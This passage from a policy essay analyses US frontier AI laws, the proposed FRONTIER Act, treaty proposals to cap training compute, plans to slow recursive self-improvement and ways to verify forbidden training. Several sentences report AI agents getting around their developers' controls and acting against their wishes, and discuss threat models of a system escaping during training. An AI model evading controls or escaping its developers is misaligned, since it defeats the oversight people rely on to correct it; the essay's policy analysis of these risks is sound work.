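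The same amendments narrowed the incidents that companies must report. In both Illinois and California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 was in force during the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but they injured nobody, so they probably did not meet this part of the definition. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company in a way that showed such a risk. The time limit for reporting starts only when a developer learns of the incident.

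None of the three laws lets officials block a release because a model is dangerous. The version of New York's law that legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred some risky releases, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. But Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments, which brought the law into line with California's by March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

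*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The description fits the California and New York laws but understates the Illinois act. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, but it applies to development. The act's annual audits also go beyond transparency.

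A more serious criticism is that the laws set no minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could publish a framework that promises almost nothing, or drop a promise by publishing a new version. The audits in Illinois will show whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, which opposes the Illinois act, similarly warns that audits without a trusted standard could be meaningless.

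The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company classed as large. Companies may comply more to avoid embarrassment and the loss of customers than to avoid the fines.

### Texas and Colorado

Texas dropped HB 1709 for the narrower HB 149, which has been in force since January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal result alone does not prove intent to discriminate. The law also limits how state agencies may use AI, for example by banning social scoring.

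Colorado's 2024 act was much broader than Texas's HB 149. As passed, it required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. Suppose an employer's software ranks women lower because it learned from past hiring decisions. In Texas, the employer would probably not have broken HB 149, though it might have broken older discrimination laws. Under the Colorado act, liability would have depended on whether the employer and the developer had taken reasonable care.

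Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. By October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* was calling Colorado the test case in the legal fight between the states and the federal government.

Other states have also become more cautious. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators have dropped wide-ranging bills, including some that would have held developers responsible for bias. Their newer bills address specific issues, such as chatbots that talk to children and employers' use of AI.

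Neither Texas's law nor Colorado's original act would do much about a model that finds software flaws. Texas's law requires intent, and the model's developer does not intend to encourage crime. Colorado's act covers discrimination, which hacking a power grid does not involve. The frontier laws, however, do not help a person who loses a job because of biased software.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026; H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House. The bill moves partway towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers above it by spending and revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million in that time. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion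 and had revenue above $5 billion.

The revenue conditions in this bill and in the state laws would exempt a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing from the duties on large developers, even though it would use its models only internally. Most duties also apply only to models above the compute threshold, so a very large company could still release another model like o1-mini without a safety report.

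In other respects the bill is stricter than the state laws. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would address the complaint about empty promises. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as reportable incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would fit the bill's definition much better than the state laws' definitions.

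Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge their safeguards, including those for internal use, at least twice a year. The organisation would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about this, since nobody has reliable figures for the benefits or the risk. The bill sets no automatic penalty for an unfavourable report, though later regulations could require the developer to fix the problems.

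The greatest power the bill would grant is the emergency order. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its release, internal use or development, including by halting a training run. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

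These procedures would have improved on the June order against Anthropic. The secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. But the secretary would have 30 days to decide the case, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order could end before the secretary reached a decision.

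The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even so, it might not have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Department had relied on export controls and cited the danger from foreign intelligence services. A future secretary could also avoid the limit by giving a reason other than catastrophic risk.

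### Where the federal proposals stand

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only one step after the FRONTIER Act's introduction, its referral to two House committees on the same day. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before the next one meets on 3 January 2027.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Stage after the November elections |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations | March | Request to Congress |
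| Great American AI Act | June | Discussion draft |
| OpenAI's blueprint | June | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Bill in committee, about to lapse |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | October | Outline for legislation |

The White House wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, notes that two earlier attempts in Congress to override state laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one of these proposals from a budget bill.

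The Great American AI Act is a broader, 269-page draft by Obernolte and Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would block state laws on model development for three years, create a voluntary federal testing programme and make companies disclose mass layoffs connected to AI. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced seven weeks later, focuses on frontier safety and sets no time limit on its override of state laws.

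Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle much of any AI bill. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) gives her framework a mixed review. He thinks a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws instead of adding to them.

OpenAI's blueprint has no legislative standing, but the company has also tried to influence the outcome through the states. It endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI called this approach a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

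### One national law or many state laws

A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it makes little sense for Illinois and New York to define a dangerous model differently. The federal government can also draw on classified intelligence and negotiate with other countries. Even Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told NBC, "The states shouldn't be doing this," and said a federal approach would be best.

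Supporters of the states reply that Congress has not acted. Without California's SB 53, no American law would now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus among the state bills. New York rewrote its law within months to match California's. Illinois will let developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, if one exists and requires audits.

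The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak for the frontier laws, which are nearly identical. It is stronger for laws on uses, since a company that hires in both Texas and Colorado may have to follow quite different rules. Yet the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier laws and leave the laws on uses in place. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as those the Act is meant to override. States could still regulate how companies and individuals use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

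This division is reasonable because states have long regulated employment and insurance. But the override covers only transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it does not clearly cover a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047. If Congress wants to prevent such bans, it will have to say so more explicitly.

### Constitutional limits

Congress can override a state law when acting within its constitutional powers, but the president cannot cancel one by executive order. President Trump's order of December 2025 instead threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that the order listed disclosure requirements for AI companies among the laws officials should examine.

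Even without a federal statute, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden trade between states too heavily. Frazier told a House subcommittee in 2025 that "unneighborly" state laws could hold back AI for all Americans. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. The frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenge on these grounds would be difficult.

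The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to licensing models, because a licence requirement can stop someone from publishing. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that the requirement unlawfully restrained a mathematician from publishing his source code. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before they decided it.

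A developer would find it harder to win a free-speech case over model weights than over source code, because programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas and nobody can read weights that way. But a developer that wants to publish weights still has a better free-speech claim than one that wants to train a model in private, so the Constitution may restrict some deployment rules more than development rules.

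If courts treat the release of a model as speech, the procedure for stopping a release will matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film licensing system must provide a prompt decision by a judge and put the burden of proof on the censor. The FRONTIER Act would put the burden on the government, but for up to 45 days it would keep courts from reviewing most objections to a provisional order. Developers could still argue in court that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional.

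Disclosure laws are legally safer but still carry some risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that having to publish a safety framework similarly forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. States would answer that a company's description of its own safety practices is much closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow.

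## Treaty proposals to limit AI training

The FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary halt a training run, but only temporarily and only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. Some researchers think governments need to act earlier and in every country at once, so they propose treaties that would limit training.

Their argument has three premises. A sufficiently capable AI system might act against its developers before they release it, a single failure of this kind could be irreversible, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. If all of this is true, rules on release would come too late. Rules on use would not help either, because prosecution cannot deter a system that has escaped its developers. People also could not learn from the mistake in the way they did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

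Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers do not write a model's goals by hand and cannot reliably read them from its weights, so a superintelligence might pursue goals that its developers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it.

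The three premises support rules on development, but not necessarily a cap on training. Strict testing rules might be enough if developers could recognise a dangerous model early and contain it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when training will produce dangerous abilities, so governments should halt training well before that point.

People disagree most about whether a system could defeat its developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers at leading AI conferences estimated how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. About 38 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and most put it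 lower. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can act against their developer's wishes before release. But Hugging Face stopped them, so the break-in doesn't show that a future system would defeat its developers.

Researchers also disagree about whether harm from AI would be irreversible. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for resilience, assume that society can recover from most harm. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Hardly anyone disputes that models are easy to copy. Koonin agrees that copying one takes seconds, but he concludes that limits on development are futile.

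### The draft treaty's limits on training and chips

The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Parties to the treaty would promise not to build superintelligence, and a new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce limits on training.

The table shows these limits and how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, would take to reach them. Sixteen is the most H100s an owner could keep in one place or link together without monitoring.

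| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to two weeks |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance; the agency may refuse, monitor or pause the run | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than four years |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned | More than five months |

The cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much compute as the cap would allow. Companies could keep using the models they already have, but could train them further only within a lower limit of 10^23. The agency's council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

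Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters and to register the type, location and serial number of each chip. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and would count broken chips as working until its inspectors had certified their destruction.

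As the table shows, these limits are not fully consistent. The owner of 16 unmonitored chips would need four years to exceed the main cap but only about five months to exceed the limit on further training. The drafters call their numbers guesses that need more study.

### Inspections, research limits and enforcement

Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously, using cameras and power measurements. They could rerun some of the reported work elsewhere to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

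A majority of the agency's 15-member council could order an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto, although they have one over complaints about biological weapons. Member countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, which could change the rules faster than a larger one.

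The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress.

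The restrictions would cover research on better training methods, training on scattered or consumer computers, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. It could interview researchers and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Many scientists would presumably find these restrictions the hardest part of the treaty to accept.

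Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone it credibly believed was building superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined the treaty. Members would agree not to retaliate against proportionate attacks, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a catastrophic war.

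A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still risk attack if it resumed forbidden work. A government that wanted to leave for more freedom to defend itself, as the Baltic states did when they left the landmine treaty, would lose the use of its clusters before it left.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and investors, give up America's lead and create powers that governments could abuse, and that the halt might last for decades. In November 2025 they thought the plan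 would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new methods could weaken it. They suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Treaties that would let frontier training continue

Proposals to limit training computation predate the book. Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed this and similar plans in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025). They found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 operations, in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, to 10^25, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. These groups agree on regulating training by the amount of computation used, but their thresholds differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

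Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Companies could train models above a threshold, but government AI safety institutes would test the models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the company pause. The treaty would also cover military models and would need both the United States and China as members.

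A government could accept this treaty without believing that superintelligence is near, which makes it easier to support than a ban. But the treaty relies on tests that do not yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing is immature, and cite a statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that its tests could not certify a system as safe. The treaty would require institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Strict institutes might never be convinced, which would turn the treaty into a ban, and lenient ones might approve every model.

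*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would also let frontier training continue. It would begin with national licensing. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs. Later, as risks grew, they might need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches. An International AI Agency would then set common standards and eventually inspect data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Like that agency, it would also promote peaceful uses of the technology.

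Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply, because members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This resembles the non-proliferation half of NPT+, which combines limits on possession with norms of use. Belfield argues that withholding chips is a powerful threat because chips go out of date within a few years, so developers have to keep buying new ones.

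He accepts that his plan would encourage smuggling, efforts to train with fewer chips, and resentment among excluded countries. He also expected the agency to begin with American allies and without China. This would make the agency easier to set up but leave out the country whose companies are closest to the American frontier. His plan also assumes that the best models will keep requiring more computation. As training costs fall, limiting computation becomes a less effective way to control older capabilities.

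### Proposals to slow self-improvement

In 2026 attention turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. Two Anthropic employees, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote in June that AI had not reached this point but might soon. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

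In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress but not an end to training. He wrote that progress had accelerated since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In a follow-up essay in November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He instead wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

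Anthropic adopted a short version itself, promising that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it hopelessly inadequate. According to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

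Häggström calculates that over six more generations of Claude, waits of 14 days would total only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so Anthropic's current promise falls far short of his goal. Even the longer waits might delay progress by less than their total, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

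Others want governments to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the pace to Amodei, whose company is winning the race he wants to slow. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urges governments to make companies limit AI self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. He is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

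The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggests a different rule, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. Howard opposes slowing AI self-improvement, but he says people who want to slow it should support this rule. He says the frontier would stop advancing by definition, but that seems wrong, because a competitor could use the leader's model to build a better one.

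All these proposals need to define what companies must stop doing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban would apply when a coding agent improves the software used for training, or when it runs experiments and picks the best results. A ban that covered any help from AI would require Anthropic to stop much of its ordinary programming, while one that covered only full automation would not yet apply to anyone.

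Anthropic's promise avoids this problem by referring to the purpose of the research, but purposes are hard to separate. A tool that finds errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable. A cap on computation is easier to define because inspectors can count operations without knowing why a company performed them.

Some people propose requiring companies to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica doubts that this would help, since public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems. He prefers testing models before internal use, but asks who would set the standard. Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun giving such access to the research organisation METR. Unlike satellite monitoring, these evaluators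 could observe how researchers use a new model.

### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin has three objections to global limits on AI development: verification, national self-interest and AI's benefits.

On self-interest, he compares AI to climate change, where countries signed agreements and then missed or abandoned their targets. He expects the temptation to cheat to be even stronger with AI because it also offers military advantages. He argues that democracies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could choose whether to comply.

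Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten every country, whoever built it, so a leader who believed this would have a selfish reason to join a treaty and enforce it. Koonin assumes that AI will remain a source of power for whoever owns it. If it does, he is probably right about how states would behave. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and there is little evidence that the American or Chinese government shares Scher and colleagues' view. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit training.

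Koonin's point about benefits is harder to answer. Few people lost anything when their government gave up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and programmers would lose something if AI stopped improving. The draft treaty would reduce these losses by keeping current models available and allowing exceptions, but it would still prevent improvements like those that helped Mozilla repair Firefox. Voters would have to accept this for years to avoid a disaster they had never seen. People would lose much less under Belfield's plan or the conditional treaty, because most development could continue.

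Koonin would accept narrow international agreements against weapons that kill without real human supervision, against using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and against using it to attack the systems that control nuclear forces. He thinks countries have more reason to agree on these and could verify them more easily. The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons suggest that agreement may still be difficult, since Russia and the United States blocked a commitment to binding rules. These agreements would do little about a system that escaped during training.

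### Whether inspectors could detect forbidden training

On verification, Koonin says that AI development has no "unique observable footprint", and that training a model with 70 billion parameters in a rented data centre looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

His example is well chosen. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the draft treaty's cap. About 1,600 H100s running at half their peak speed could do this in three months, and they would fit inside an ordinary data centre. A satellite could not identify the work, but the company that rented out the chips would have a record of who had used 1,600 of them for three months.

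The claim is much weaker for the largest models. Belfield projected in 2024 that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide a run of that size in the bedroom or bunker Koonin describes. Chip production is also concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps depend on one to three companies, while sensitive types of nuclear equipment each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of advanced chips.

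Finding a data centre is easier than learning what its chips are doing. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices built into chips.

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customs, sales and financial records | Who bought chips | Usable now |
| Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
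| Cloud companies' records | Who rented many chips, and for how long | Usable now if the law requires reports |
| Inspections | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Usable now if the country admits inspectors |
| Timed signals to chips | Roughly where a chip is | Still in development |
| Monitoring built into chips | Whether a chip is training a model | Still research |

An inspector would locate a chip by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which takes longer from farther away. Other designs would disable a chip whose owner lacked permission, or limit the connections between chips so that nobody could link enough of them for a large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a threshold. Many existing chips would need new parts or have to be replaced before such methods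 worked. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks are at an early stage and that inspectors must first know where the chips are.

The proposed treaty would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. This is difficult because both use the same chips, and some training methods involve running a model to generate huge numbers of answers before updating its weights. Until better tools exist, the only simple check is whether a chip is switched off.

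A low cap also makes violations easier to hide. About 260 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in three months at half their peak speed, and they would fit in one room. A higher cap would make violations easier for inspectors to find but allow more dangerous models.

Even so, inspectors have a better chance of detecting forbidden training than forbidden use. Training above the cap takes hundreds of chips and usually weeks or months, so inspectors have time to notice a purchase of chips or get a tip from an employee. Someone who uses a finished model to break into a network may need only a few chips for an afternoon. The victim may notice the damage, but an inspector who saw the computation beforehand could easily mistake it for a legitimate security test.

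Forbidden research would be the hardest violation to detect, because two people could work out a better training method with a whiteboard and a few unregistered chips. Koonin's claim that a bedroom can be a laboratory is most convincing for this kind of research.
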